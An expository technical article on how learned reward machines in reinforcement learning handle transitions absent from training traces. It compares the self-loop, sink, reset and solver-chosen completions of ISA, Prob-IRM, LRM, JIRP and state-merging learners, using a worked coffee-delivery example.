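# What a learned reward machine does with transitions it never observed

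## What is an unobserved transition, and why does a learned machine need a rule for it?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that rewards a reinforcement learning agent according to the events the agent has brought about so far. At each time step, it reads which events have just occurred, moves to one of its few internal states and outputs a numerical reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* as a format for writing rewards by hand. Soon afterwards, researchers began to learn the machines from an agent's recorded experience, among them Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Recorded experience is finite, so it usually lacks some combinations of machine state and event,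 which are called unobserved transitions. The data don't supply a next state or a reward for these transitions, but the machine needs both when it runs on live events.

### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, an agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is a sum of future rewards, r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ..., where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds about 0.35 to the return if it is ten steps away and about 0.12 if it is twenty steps away. The agent therefore prefers the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

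In the textbook setting, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many tasks do not fit this. The standard example is a small office laid out as a 9 by 12 grid of tiles, with coffee machines, a mail room, an office and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. If the task is to bring coffee to the office, the agent should receive a reward of 1 at the office tile if it has already fetched coffee and 0 otherwise, but its position does not show whether it has.

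A reward machine keeps the relevant part of the history in its own state. Its input at each step is a label rather than the grid itself. The label is the set of named events, or propositions, that are true at that step, and a labelling function supplied by the designer produces it. Stepping onto a coffee tile produces the label {c}, and stepping onto ordinary floor produces the empty label. The sequence of labels from one episode is a trace. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, sort traces into three types. A goal trace ends with the task complete, a dead-end trace ends in failure (a broken decoration, for instance), and an incomplete trace stops before either has happened.

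The agent then chooses its actions based on both its place in the environment and the current state of the machine. Given both, the reward again depends only on the latest step, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work.

### The definition asks for every pair

Formally, a reward machine over a set of propositions P consists of a finite set of states U, an initial state u0, and two functions:

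- a transition function δ: U × 2^P → U, which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function r: U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the payment.

The symbol 2^P stands for the set of all labels that one can form from P. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, use this version of the definition for machines that an agent learns. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add terminal states that end the episode. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, name one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure, and let the reward depend on the machine state before and after the move. In all of these versions, and in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the transition function is total, which means that each state, combined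 with each label, has exactly one successor. Alechina and Logan say explicitly in their slides for *Lecture 2* that both the next state and the reward exist "for every state" and every event.

The office world has eight propositions, which give 2^8 = 256 possible labels. A machine with two non-terminal states therefore needs 512 entries, one for each pair of state and label. If no tile carries two marks, only nine labels can occur (eight single events and the empty label), so only 18 entries matter.

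People who write reward machines by hand can fill in the transition table with a few edges. They put a guard on each edge, a logical formula that many labels satisfy, and often add an edge marked "otherwise" for the remaining labels. The "otherwise" edge determines how the machine handles every event the designer did not name. The designer can decide this because they know the task, but a learner has to decide it without that knowledge.

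Xu and colleagues pose the learning problem as follows: given a finite sample of label sequences and their rewards, construct a machine that reproduces all those rewards with as few states as possible. This consistency condition constrains only the pairs of state and label that the machine passes through when run on the sample. An unobserved transition is a pair that no training trace exercises, and a completion assigns a next state and a reward to every unobserved transition. Any learner whose output satisfies the definition of a reward machine has produced a completion, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

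The reward half of a completion often comes from a formula. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues estimate a pair's reward as its average in the data, dividing the total reward received at that pair by the number of visits plus a small constant ε. For a pair with no visits, this is 0 divided by ε, so every unobserved transition gets a reward of 0.

The machine has to return a next state even for an unfamiliar pair, because the agent's policy depends on that state to choose an action. Training also looks up many pairs that are not on the agent's own path. In Q-learning for reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed along with the machines themselves, each step in the environment updates the value estimates for every machine state, as if the machine had been in that state at the time. When the agent visits the mail room, for example, the algorithm looks up the mail event from every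 machine state.

### Why a pair goes unobserved

Sometimes the label itself is missing from the data. An agent that never entered the mail room during training leaves no evidence about what mail does. The integer-programming version of LRM, the optimisation model of Toro Icarte and colleagues, has decision variables only for transitions on labels that appear in the traces. The optimisation therefore chooses no transition for any other label, and whoever runs the machine must add one by some other means.

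In other cases the agent has seen the label before, but never from the state in question. Suppose the agent has fetched coffee many times but has never gone back for a second cup. All the plentiful data about the coffee event then come from the state before the first cup, and there is no way to tell whether they also apply afterward. LRM does produce an entry here, because one of its constraints requires exactly one successor for each state and each label in the set. If neither the data nor the objective gives a reason to choose one successor over another, the solver picks one arbitrarily, and the entry is a solver-chosen completion.

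Some pairs of machine state and event cannot occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three rooms in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A good machine for this world has a state that means "the cookie is in the blue room". The agent cannot find a cookie in the green room from that state, so the entry for that event can hold anything. Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that several machines can encode the same reward function, agreeing on all label sequences the environment can generate and differing on others.

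An entry for an impossible pair is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change. But when a pair is missing from a finite dataset, the learner can't tell whether it is impossible or merely rare. The main guarantee for LRM avoids this problem by assuming that the number and length of the traces tend to infinity and that the exploring policy gives every action more than some fixed probability in every situation. Under those conditions, every pair the environment allows eventually appears and only the impossible ones remain unobserved, but a learner with a few hundred episodes has no such assurance.

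### A coffee delivery with five gaps

A cut-down office makes all this concrete. It has four propositions: coffee (c), the office (o), the mail room (m) and a decoration (d). At most one event occurs at a time, so there are five labels, counting the empty one. The task is to fetch coffee and then reach the office. The machine has an accepting and a rejecting state, neither of which it can leave. Entering the accepting state pays 1 and every other move pays 0. Since the reward follows from the next state, completing this machine comes down to choosing next states. (If each pair could carry any number as its reward, there would be infinitely many completions.)

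The agent has recorded two traces:

- (empty, c, empty, o), a goal trace;
- (empty, o, empty, o), an incomplete trace.

The machine also follows two conventions. It enters the accepting state only on the last label of a goal trace, because that is when the reward arrives. It always stays in the same state on the empty label, because that label means no event occurred.

One non-terminal state is too few. The machine would have to accept on o to fit the goal trace and refuse to accept on o to fit the incomplete one. So there must be a second state, u1, beside the initial state u0. Coffee has to lead from u0 to u1; otherwise the goal trace would arrive at its final o in u0, where the incomplete trace also reads an o and earns nothing. From u1 the office leads to acceptance. In the incomplete trace the first o must leave the machine in u0, since a move to u1 would make the second o accept. This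 fixes five entries:

- (u0, empty) → u0
- (u0, c) → u1
- (u0, o) → u0
- (u1, empty) → u1
- (u1, o) → accepting

Without the convention about the empty label, one other machine with two non-terminal states fits both traces. In that machine, the empty label swaps u0 and u1, coffee keeps the machine in u1, and the office leads from u0 to acceptance and from u1 to u0. Its open pairs are different because the traces exercise (u1, c) but never (u0, c). Whether a transition counts as unobserved therefore depends on the machine as well as on the traces.

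Preprocessing matters for a similar reason. Parac and colleagues delete empty labels from their traces and then merge identical neighbours. This would reduce the incomplete trace to a single o and allow (u0, o) to go to u1. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues also merge repeated labels, and when they do, they add a constraint that a label leading into a state cannot also lead out of it. That constraint would force (u1, c) to stay in u1. The example uses the full traces without this constraint.

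Two non-terminal states and five labels make ten state-label pairs, five of which were never observed: (u0, m), (u0, d), (u1, c), (u1, m) and (u1, d). The labels m and d never appear in the data, and c appears only in u0. Each unobserved pair can lead to u0, u1, the accepting state or the rejecting state, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 ways to complete the machine.

All 1,024 machines are consistent with the data, because neither trace uses an open entry. Requiring the fewest states doesn't rule any out either, since they all have the same four. In 781 of them (1,024 minus the 3^5 = 243 that avoid it), at least one open pair leads straight to acceptance, so the agent might collect the full reward for, say, walking into the mail room without any coffee. The count doesn't measure how often a real learner would produce such a machine. More data would rule some out. For example, another goal trace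 (c, m, o) would force (u1, m) to stay in u1, leaving 256 machines.

A default is a general rule that picks one of the 1,024 completions without evidence about the particular event. Three simple defaults come up repeatedly below.

Under the self-loop default, an unobserved transition leaves the machine state unchanged. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues build this into their transition function, which keeps the machine in its present state if the current label satisfies no formula on an outgoing edge. The idea is that a machine records key events and, in the words of *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), "everything else is ignored". Xu and colleagues use the same convention in their diagram of a hand-written machine, where every edge they did not draw is a self-loop with a reward of 0.

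The sink default sends every unobserved transition to a rejecting state that the machine cannot leave. The reset default sends it back to the initial state, so the agent loses its progress.

Scoring these rules requires knowing the right answers, so we assume the true task follows the Coffee task of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, in which a broken decoration is a dead end. Mail and a second cup of coffee are harmless.

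| Open pair | True next state | Self-loop | Sink | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u0, m) | u0 | u0 | rejecting | u0 |
| (u0, d) | rejecting | u0 | rejecting | u0 |
| (u1, c) | u1 | u1 | rejecting | u0 |
| (u1, m) | u1 | u1 | rejecting | u0 |
| (u1, d) | rejecting | u1 | rejecting | u0 |
| Correct | | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

None of the three defaults reproduces the true machine. The self-loop default is wrong only at the decorations, which are the only transitions the sink default gets right. The reset default gets only (u0, m) right, because returning to the start and staying put are the same move there.

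It would be a mistake to read 3, 2, 1 as a ranking of the rules. The score depends on the task, and other tasks fit the same two traces equally well:

| Task | Self-loop | Sink | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorations break; mail and a second coffee are harmless | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing breaks; all three events are harmless | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mail, decorations and a second coffee all end the task in failure | 0 | 5 | 0 |
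| The agent spills its coffee at the mail room or a decoration and must fetch more | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Some of the benchmark tasks that Alechina and Logan reproduce in their slides are strict, like the task in the third row. The agent must touch coloured balls in a fixed order and may not touch a ball of any other colour. In other tasks, all three defaults are wrong. The CoffeeMail task of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues requires the agent to deliver both coffee and mail, so the mail event should move the machine to a state that records it, and staying, failing and starting over are all incorrect. The two traces rule out that task, since coffee alone would not have completed it.

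## How do learners that search for a compact machine fill the gaps?

Several learners treat choosing a reward machine as a search problem. Their designers define what it means for a machine to fit the traces, add a measure of size or quality, and pass both to a general-purpose solver. That measure largely determines how the machine handles an unobserved transition. If every edge between two different states adds to the size, the solver leaves out each edge that the traces don't require, and the machine stays in its current state on all other events. If the measure counts only the number of states, or only the quality of the machine's predictions, every target state for an unobserved transition scores the same, and the solver returns whichever one it happens to reach.

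### ISA charges for edges but not for self-loops

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call their method ISA, short for Induction of Subgoal Automata. They write the machine as a logic program and learn it with ILASP, a system that searches for the smallest set of logical rules that agrees with given examples. ILASP receives three inputs:

- Background rules, which describe how any machine reads a trace. One of them is the self-loop default.
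- A pool of candidate rules, from which ILASP builds the machine. Each candidate either creates an edge from one state to a different state or adds a condition to such an edge.
- The traces. The machine must finish every goal trace in the accepting state, every dead-end trace in the rejecting state and every incomplete trace in neither.

The pool contains no self-loops, so ILASP never learns one. The background rule supplies them all, and they add nothing to the size of the program.

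By a hand count, the smallest program for the two coffee traces has four rules. Two create an edge from u0 to u1 and restrict it to labels with coffee, and the other two create an edge from u1 to acceptance and restrict it to labels with the office. The rival machine from the previous section, in which the empty label swaps u0 and u1, needs six rules. ISA therefore selects the intended machine by size, without a special convention about empty labels. All five open pairs become self-loops, so the machine is wrong only at the decorations.

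The count relies on the example's other convention, that a machine accepts only on the last label of a goal trace. ISA checks only the state where each trace ends, and a machine can't leave the accepting state. A machine with a single edge from u0 to the accepting state on coffee would therefore also fit both traces, with only two rules, and it would reward the agent for fetching coffee and never delivering it. ISA discards such a machine once the agent produces an incomplete trace that the machine accepts. Parac and colleagues rule out such machines in advance in Prob-IRM, their successor to ISA. They add the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as incomplete examples to prevent overgeneralisation, and they forbid the machine to reach the final state of a goal or dead-end trace before the last label.

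A rejecting edge, by contrast, has to come from the data. If there are no dead-end traces, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues remove the rejecting state from the problem to make the search smaller, so the coffee machine could not represent a broken decoration. Suppose the agent then breaks one at the start of an episode and records the dead-end trace (empty, d). The smallest repair adds a rejecting edge from u0 and none from u1. A decoration that breaks after the agent has fetched coffee still leaves the machine in u1 until the agent records a trace such as (empty, c, empty, d), so ISA has to learn the same danger separately for each state in which it matters.

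### Guards reach labels that no trace contained

The self-loop rule applies only when no guard matches, and guards often match labels that the learner never saw. So far the coffee example has allowed at most one event at a time. If one tile holds both a coffee machine and a mailbox, it produces the label {c, m}. This label satisfies the guard "c", so the machine moves from u0 to u1 as if the agent had found coffee alone. The guard "c and not o and not m and not d" matches only {c}, so with it the machine would stay in u0 and the agent would get no credit for the coffee it picked up.

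ISA leans towards the short guard, because every event that a guard tests adds a rule to the program. Short guards match many labels. If any combination of the four events can occur, there are 16 labels and 32 pairs of non-terminal state and label. The two traces exercise five of these pairs and leave 27 open. The four-rule program completes them as follows:

| State | Unobserved labels | A guard moves the machine | The machine stays |
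|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 13 | 7, to u1 | 6 |
| u1 | 14 | 7, to acceptance | 7 |

More than half of the open pairs follow a guard rather than the self-loop rule, and seven of them give the full reward. One of the seven is {o, d} in u1, where the agent breaks a decoration on the office tile while delivering the coffee. If guards matched only exact labels, all 27 would be self-loops. ISA therefore defaults to a self-loop only for labels that no guard covers.

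Guards can also produce ties. ISA requires that no label satisfy two edges from one state to different states, so it makes one edge require an event that the other forbids. After the dead-end trace (empty, d), u0 has an edge for coffee and an edge for decorations. ILASP can separate them by adding "not c" to the decoration edge or "not d" to the coffee edge. Both programs have the same size and fit the same traces, but on {c, d} the first machine counts the coffee and the second records a failure.

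The published machines for the Coffee task differ in the same way. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' machine, a label with both coffee and a decoration leads from the initial state to the state for "has coffee", while in Parac and colleagues' machine it leads to the rejecting state. The difference never appears in the office grid because no tile there has both coffee and a decoration.

### What noisy sensors change

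*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM for agents whose event detectors make mistakes, and Parać and colleagues extended it in 2026. The extended version uses the same background rule for self-loops and the same kind of candidate pool as ISA, but noise affects how much the completion matters.

With perfect detectors, the machine reads one label per step and never uses its entries for impossible labels, so a designer can safely ignore them. With noisy detectors, the agent has only a probability for each event, so it keeps a probability distribution over machine states. To update it, the agent adds up the outcomes of every label, including the impossible ones, each weighted by its probability. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a coffee detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity fires in an office grid where 2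 of 108 tiles have coffee. Because coffee is rare, the probability that the agent has found some is only 0.65. The label that combines coffee and the office never occurs in this grid, but its entry still enters the calculation with a weight of about 0.65 × 0.0001, or 0.000065. This weight grows with the noise.

Allowing for noise can also leave observed transitions as self-loops. ISA must fit every trace, whereas Prob-IRM attaches a penalty to each example and minimises the length of the program plus the penalties of the examples it fails to fit. If a rejecting edge adds more to the program's length than the total penalty of the dead-end examples it would explain, the best program omits the edge, and the machine stays in the same state after a failure that the agent has seen. Parac and colleagues give a small logic problem with two examples, each carrying a penalty of 1. A rule of length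 2 would fit both and score 2, but the empty program fits one and scores 1, so it is preferred. To keep rare outcomes from being ignored, they weight each example inversely to the number of examples of its type, so that each of a handful of dead-end traces carries more weight than each of hundreds of incomplete ones.

A self-loop that was only a default in one round can even count as evidence in the next. A trained agent mostly repeats near-optimal routes, so its recent traces lack variety. Parac and colleagues compensate by generating extra examples from the machine in use. They list every path from the initial state to a terminal state, take all subsequences of the guards along each path, convert them to traces and classify them with the machine. For a machine that requires visits to A, B, C and D in order, one such trace contains only C. No edge from the initial state matches C, so the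 machine stays there and the trace is added to the training set as incomplete, whether or not the agent ever began an episode that way. A setting controls the weight of these examples, and zero discards them.

### LRM scores predictions, so unused entries are free

LRM, the optimisation model of Toro Icarte and colleagues, looks for the machine that best predicts the next label, within the maximum number of states that the user sets. It doesn't penalise edges or states. Toro Icarte and colleagues reject the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, because it can be useless as a memory. In their cookie world, a machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie gets every reward right but doesn't record which room the cookie is in.

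For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that came next in the traces when the machine was in u just after reading σ. LRM minimises

Σ over traces i and steps t of log |N(x_{i,t}, σ_{i,t})|,

where σ_{i,t} is the label at step t of trace i and x_{i,t} is the machine state at that point. If only one label ever followed, the step costs log 1 = 0. If two different labels followed, it costs log 2, or about 0.69.

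Changing the target of a pair that no trace exercises doesn't change the states the machine passes through on any trace. Every x_{i,t} and every set N therefore stays the same, and so does the sum. This means that all completions of the same machine have the same objective value.

The coffee traces are short enough to count how many machines tie for the lowest score. Two states and three labels (empty, c and o) give six state-label pairs, and so 2^6 = 64 ways to choose their targets. LRM starts in u0 and makes its first transition on the second label of each trace. The first label is empty in both traces, followed by c in one and o in the other. Each of these two steps adds log 2 to the score under any machine, so no machine can score below 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Of the 64 machines, 24 reach this minimum.

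One of the 24 machines moves from u0 to u1 on either coffee or the office and stays in u1 on the empty label, so its state records only that something has happened. Neither trace exercises (u0, empty) or (u1, c), so LRM does not constrain whether the machine changes state on a step onto bare floor at the start or on a second coffee. The target of (u1, o) is also free, because both traces exercise that pair only on their last label, and no later observation tests the new state. The entries that the solver fills arbitrarily in LRM can therefore include some observed pairs.

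The machine that tracks coffee is not among the 24. Its loss is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, because in these two traces it helps less than the others in predicting the next label. The search ignores rewards, which LRM estimates afterwards. LRM is meant for far more data than two traces, and Toro Icarte and colleagues test it on training sets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps. More data exercise more pairs, but any pair that remains unexercised is still unconstrained.

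#### Self-loops that compression forces

Toro Icarte and colleagues deliberately fill one class of gaps. An agent crossing a hallway reads the same label many times in a row, so they usually shorten the traces by merging repeats. This creates new unobserved transitions, because the compressed traces contain no consecutive repeats but the live agent will still encounter them. A machine could fit the compressed traces perfectly and still change state with every further step along the hallway.

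The extra constraint for compressed traces prevents this. For all states u and u′ and every label σ in the data,

if δ(u′, σ) = u, then δ(u, σ) = u.

This rule is much narrower than ISA's self-loop because it keeps the machine in place only for labels that lead into the state in question. It reduces the 24 tied machines counted above to 10. It also assumes that repetition carries no information, which would be wrong for a task such as pressing a button twice.

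#### How the solvers break the remaining ties

How the remaining ties are broken depends on how the model is solved. Toro Icarte and colleagues formulate LRM for two kinds of exact solver, integer programming and constraint programming. The constraint-programming version has one variable for each pair of a state and a seen label, and the variable's value is the next state. Both versions require the solver to choose a next state for every such pair, and neither includes a preference among next states that score the same. The choice can then depend on details unrelated to the task, such as the order in which the solver tries values.

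The arbitrary entries are easier to trace in their local search. The algorithm starts from a random machine, with every machine of permitted size equally likely. It then examines all machines that differ from the current one in a single transition, moves to the best of them if it scores strictly better, and repeats until no single change helps. Changing an unused entry never improves the score, so the entry keeps its value from the random draw unless an earlier machine in the search used it and the algorithm changed it then.

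The 2019 version of LRM uses tabu search, which moves to the best neighbour it has not visited recently, even if the score doesn't improve. These moves can change unused entries. But the search replaces its best machine only when it finds one with a strictly better score, so it returns the first machine it found with the best score it reached.

This matters in practice because local search performs best on large datasets. In the cookie world, with a million steps of experience, a limit of five states and ten minutes of computing time, it reached an average cost of 26,463, compared with 28,226 for constraint programming and 31,075 for integer programming. Raising the limit to ten states lowered the cost by only about 1. Yet every extra state needs a target for each label, and if the traces never reach a state, all of its state-label pairs are unobserved.

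Local search may also add or remove a transition in a single step. The formal definition does not allow for a missing transition, and Toro Icarte and colleagues do not specify what the machine does when it needs one. Staying in its current state would be a natural reading. Removing an unused transition leaves the score unchanged, so plain local search would not do it, but the question still arises if the random starting machine can lack transitions.

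An arbitrary transition in LRM cannot give the agent reward directly, because the reward estimate for a pair without visits is 0. But it can move the machine to a state where an event already observed there gives reward. Suppose the agent has encountered mail only after fetching coffee. The pair (u0, m) then has no visits, and if the random draw sends it to u1, the machine responds to a visit to the mail room as if the agent had fetched coffee.

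### SAT solvers return any machine that fits

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. JIRP, Xu and colleagues' method for joint inference of reward machines and policies, uses a SAT solver to look for a machine with one state that reproduces the rewards in the sample, then a machine with two states, and so on until it finds one. This finds the smallest number of states but doesn't rank the machines of that size, so under the coffee example's conventions the solver may return any of the 1,024 completions.

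In JIRP, the solution sets both the transitions and the rewards, and the consistency condition restricts neither for an unobserved pair. Unlike LRM, JIRP could therefore produce a machine that directly rewards an event no agent ever tried. An encoding could favor zero rewards or self-loops, but the two properties that Xu and colleagues require of their formulas don't include this. A formula must have a solution exactly when a consistent machine of the given size exists, and the solution must contain enough information to build one.

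JIRP's gaps can also include pairs the agent has already visited, because the sample contains only counterexamples, which are episodes whose rewards differed from the current machine's output. An agent may visit a pair hundreds of times without any of those episodes entering the sample, if the machine is right each time. When a counterexample then triggers a new search, the next machine need not preserve what the previous one got right about that pair. Any resulting mistake can produce a new counterexample.

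Xu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, JIRP almost surely learns a machine that agrees with the true one on every label sequence the environment can produce. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For an office of 108 tiles and a machine with four states, that is about 3 × 10^33 steps, but their office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. For speed, they also used a state-merging algorithm instead of the SAT search in those experiments, so the results don't test solver-chosen completions.

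*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) keeps the SAT search but drops the assumption that the agent knows which events occur where. The agent labels its experience according to its current beliefs, and a wrong belief about a single location can mean that no machine reproduces the rewards. The search may then keep adding states to fit the inconsistent sample. This takes more computing time and creates more gaps, since every new state needs a transition for every label.

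#### Policies as evidence

Some SAT-based learners observe an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) assume that the learner receives the environment states the expert passes through and the expert's action probabilities after each history. The learner receives no rewards or labels, and must infer both the machine's transitions and the labelling function.

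The main constraint comes from differences in the expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the coffee task, the expert heads for the coffee machine when it has no coffee and for the office when it does, so the two histories must end in different states. Another constraint requires each pair of machine state and proposition to have exactly one successor, and this is the only constraint on pairs that no comparison of histories involves.

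An expert's behaviour can fill gaps that rewards leave open. The two coffee traces contain no information about a second cup, but an expert who has picked one up still heads for the office, unlike an expert who has no coffee. In a machine with only u0 and u1 as non-terminal states, this difference rules out a return to u0, so (u1, c) must stay in u1. However, the learner needs to know how the expert would act after histories that a good expert seldom produces.

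Shehab and colleagues prove that if a machine fits all comparisons between histories of up to |S| · u_max² steps, it also fits all comparisons between longer histories. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the maximum number of machine states. For 108 tiles and four machine states, the bound is 1,728 steps. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, which addresses the same problem with known labels, shows that with shallower data, the learned machine is still guaranteed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, but only up to the observed depth. Agreement up to an arbitrary depth does not generally ensure agreement beyond it, so a dataset of short histories can leave later transitions to the solver.

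Even at full depth, some entries remain arbitrary. Shehab and colleagues let the user set the number of propositions as high as the number of environment states. If the solver assigns no location to one of these propositions, its transitions can take any value, which is harmless as long as the labelling stays the same. They also offer an optional constraint, identical to LRM's rule for compressed traces, for tasks where an event's duration doesn't matter.

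### The learners side by side

"Stated" in the last column means that the paper specifies the rule. "Implied" means that the rule follows from the published formulas or pseudocode.

| Learner | What an unobserved pair does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ISA (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues) | Follows a guard if one matches; otherwise stays | Stated in the definition of the transition function |
| Prob-IRM (Parac and colleagues) | Same as ISA | Stated in the background rules |
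| LRM with an exact solver (Toro Icarte and colleagues) | Seen label: solver-chosen target | Implied by the objective and constraints |
| LRM with compressed traces | Stays if the same label leads into the state; otherwise as in the other LRM rows | Stated as a constraint |
| LRM with local search | Usually keeps the target from the random starting machine | Implied by the pseudocode |
| LRM, after removal of a transition | Unspecified | The paper is silent |
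| JIRP with a SAT solver (Xu and colleagues) | Solver-chosen target and reward | Implied by the consistency condition |
| *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* | Same as JIRP | Implied; the method adopts JIRP's search |
| *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* | Solver-chosen where the observed policy does not settle it | Implied by the limited-depth guarantee |
| Active inference (Shehab and colleagues) | Solver-chosen target; the optional constraint forces some self-loops | Implied by the constraints; the optional self-loops are stated |

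## How do state-merging and query-based learners fill the gaps?

The methods in the previous section search a space of possible machines. State merging instead arranges the traces in a tree and combines parts that seem to behave alike. Query-based learners request the traces they lack. Neither approach needs a default while it builds the machine, but merging usually leaves a machine with missing edges, and a query may require events that the agent cannot bring about.

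### The two coffee traces as a tree

A prefix tree has one node for every sequence of labels with which some trace begins. The two coffee traces share only their first label, so their tree has eight nodes:

| Node | Labels read so far | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| n0 | none | empty → n1 |
| n1 | empty | c → n2, o → n3 |
| n2 | empty, c | empty → n4 |
| n3 | empty, o | empty → n5 |
| n4 | empty, c, empty | o → n6 |
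| n5 | empty, o, empty | o → n7 |
| n6 (accepting) | empty, c, empty, o | none |
| n7 | empty, o, empty, o | none |

The tree reproduces only the recorded traces. With five possible labels, the seven non-accepting nodes need 35 edges, and the tree has seven of them. Most of the 28 missing edges are missing only because the tree has a separate state for every history.

Merging n0 and n1 produces a state with the outgoing edges of both, which are the edge for the empty label from n0 and the edges for coffee and the office from n1. The old edge from n0 to n1 now starts and ends in the merged state, so it becomes a self-loop. *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* illustrates the same effect with a five-node tree that recognises finitely many sequences. One merge creates a loop, and the machine then recognises infinitely many.

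This merge fills three gaps. Before it, n0 had no edge for coffee or the office, because no recorded episode began with either event, and n1 had no edge for a second empty label. After it, an agent that starts an episode on a coffee tile moves to n2, just as if it had first stepped on bare floor. The learner took this transition from the other history after classing the two histories as equivalent, rather than from a default.

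### Merging until something contradicts it

Merging two states can force other merges. If both states have an edge for the same label, the targets of those edges must merge too, because the machine can have only one successor for each state and label. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call these implied merges. In their first worked example, one attempted merge combines four of the six tree nodes into one state and the other two into another. AALpy, which they extend, is an open-source Python library for learning finite-state machines.

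In the coffee tree, an implied merge separates the histories with and without coffee. If the learner tries to merge n2 into the start state, it must merge n4 as well, because on the empty label the start state returns to itself and n2 moves to n4. But the office label leads from n4 to the accepting node and from the start state to n3, which isn't accepting, so the learner rejects the merge and keeps n2 as a second state.

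Node n3 merges into the start state and brings n5 and n7 with it, n4 merges with n2, and n6 stays separate because it is the only accepting node. The result is the intended machine, with u0, u1, an accepting state and the five entries that the traces exercise.

The finished machine has no other edges, as is true of state merging in general. A merge redirects or combines edges but never adds a label that neither state had. Every edge in the finished machine therefore comes from an edge in the tree, which lies on at least one trace. Merging can fill a gap in one history with a transition observed after another, but a pair that remains unobserved in the final machine has no edge. Here the five open pairs from the first section are all missing, and so is the rejecting state.

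The order of merging also matters. AALpy and FlexFringe, a C++ tool from Delft University of Technology, use the red-blue framework. Red nodes are states the learner has settled on, and blue nodes are their direct successors. The learner tries to merge each blue node with a red one and turns it red if every merge fails. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2025) describes a setting called redfixed that rejects any merge that would add a new edge to a red state. On the coffee tree, it would block the first merge, because n1 would add coffee and office edges to the red start state. The machine would then have no edge for an episode that starts with coffee.

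#### Leaves merge too easily

A leaf of the tree has no outgoing edges, so only its own label can rule out a merge. Suppose the agent breaks a decoration and records the dead-end trace (empty, d). If the training data distinguish only goal traces from all others, the new leaf has the same label as the start state. The learner merges them, which turns the observed failure into a self-loop, and the machine stays in u0 after a broken decoration.

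If dead ends have their own label, the leaf can't merge with any ordinary state and becomes a rejecting state. Even then, as with ISA, only u0 gains an edge to it, and (u1, d) still has no transition.

Reward machines that put rewards on edges rather than states have a similar problem after success. The leaf that follows a delivery has no accepting label in that format, so it can merge with the start state. Von Berg and Aichernig's second worked example ends with a leaf merged into the start state. A reward machine for coffee delivery built this way would give a reward of 1 for the delivery and return to its start state, which is harmless only if the episode ends there.

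Scarce data make unsupported merges more common. Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that Alergia, a merging algorithm based on a statistical test, almost always merges rare states because there is never enough evidence against merging them. With its default settings and 20 short training sequences, it returns a machine with a single state. Every transition in that machine is a self-loop, even though nobody chose self-loops as the default.

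One remedy is to prefer merges that survive more comparisons, as evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) does. In the coffee tree, one comparison of nodes supports merging n0 with n1, while three support merging n3 into the start state. Another remedy is to forbid merges the designer knows are wrong. Von Berg and Aichernig test several algorithms on a faulty car alarm with only 200 traces of 10 to 20 random inputs. One version that uses evidence scores still learns a self-loop at the initial state that mixes up different conditions of the car. When they allow merges only between histories that leave the car in the same condition (locked or unlocked, open or closed), the learned model has a single mistake. In the coffee task, the corresponding rule would forbid merging a history that includes coffee with one that doesn't.

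### What the software does with a missing edge

A partial machine is usually treated as an acceptor, which accepts a sequence if its path ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A path that breaks off never reaches such an end, so the sequence is rejected. In the merged coffee machine, (c, m, o) has no path past the mail room, so it earns nothing. A missing edge therefore has the same effect as an edge to a rejecting sink, although the learner never added one.

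AALpy's internal format allows missing transitions because Von Berg and Aichernig define the transitions as a partial function. They also let users attach a postprocessing function that can alter the machine after merging, and a user could write one that adds self-loops, edges to a sink or edges back to the start. In *Common interface for all automaton types*, on the project's discussion page, zwergziege describes an existing helper function, make_input_complete, which adds an edge wherever a state lacks one for some input. Both functions complete the machine in a separate step after learning, using a rule that doesn't come from the traces.

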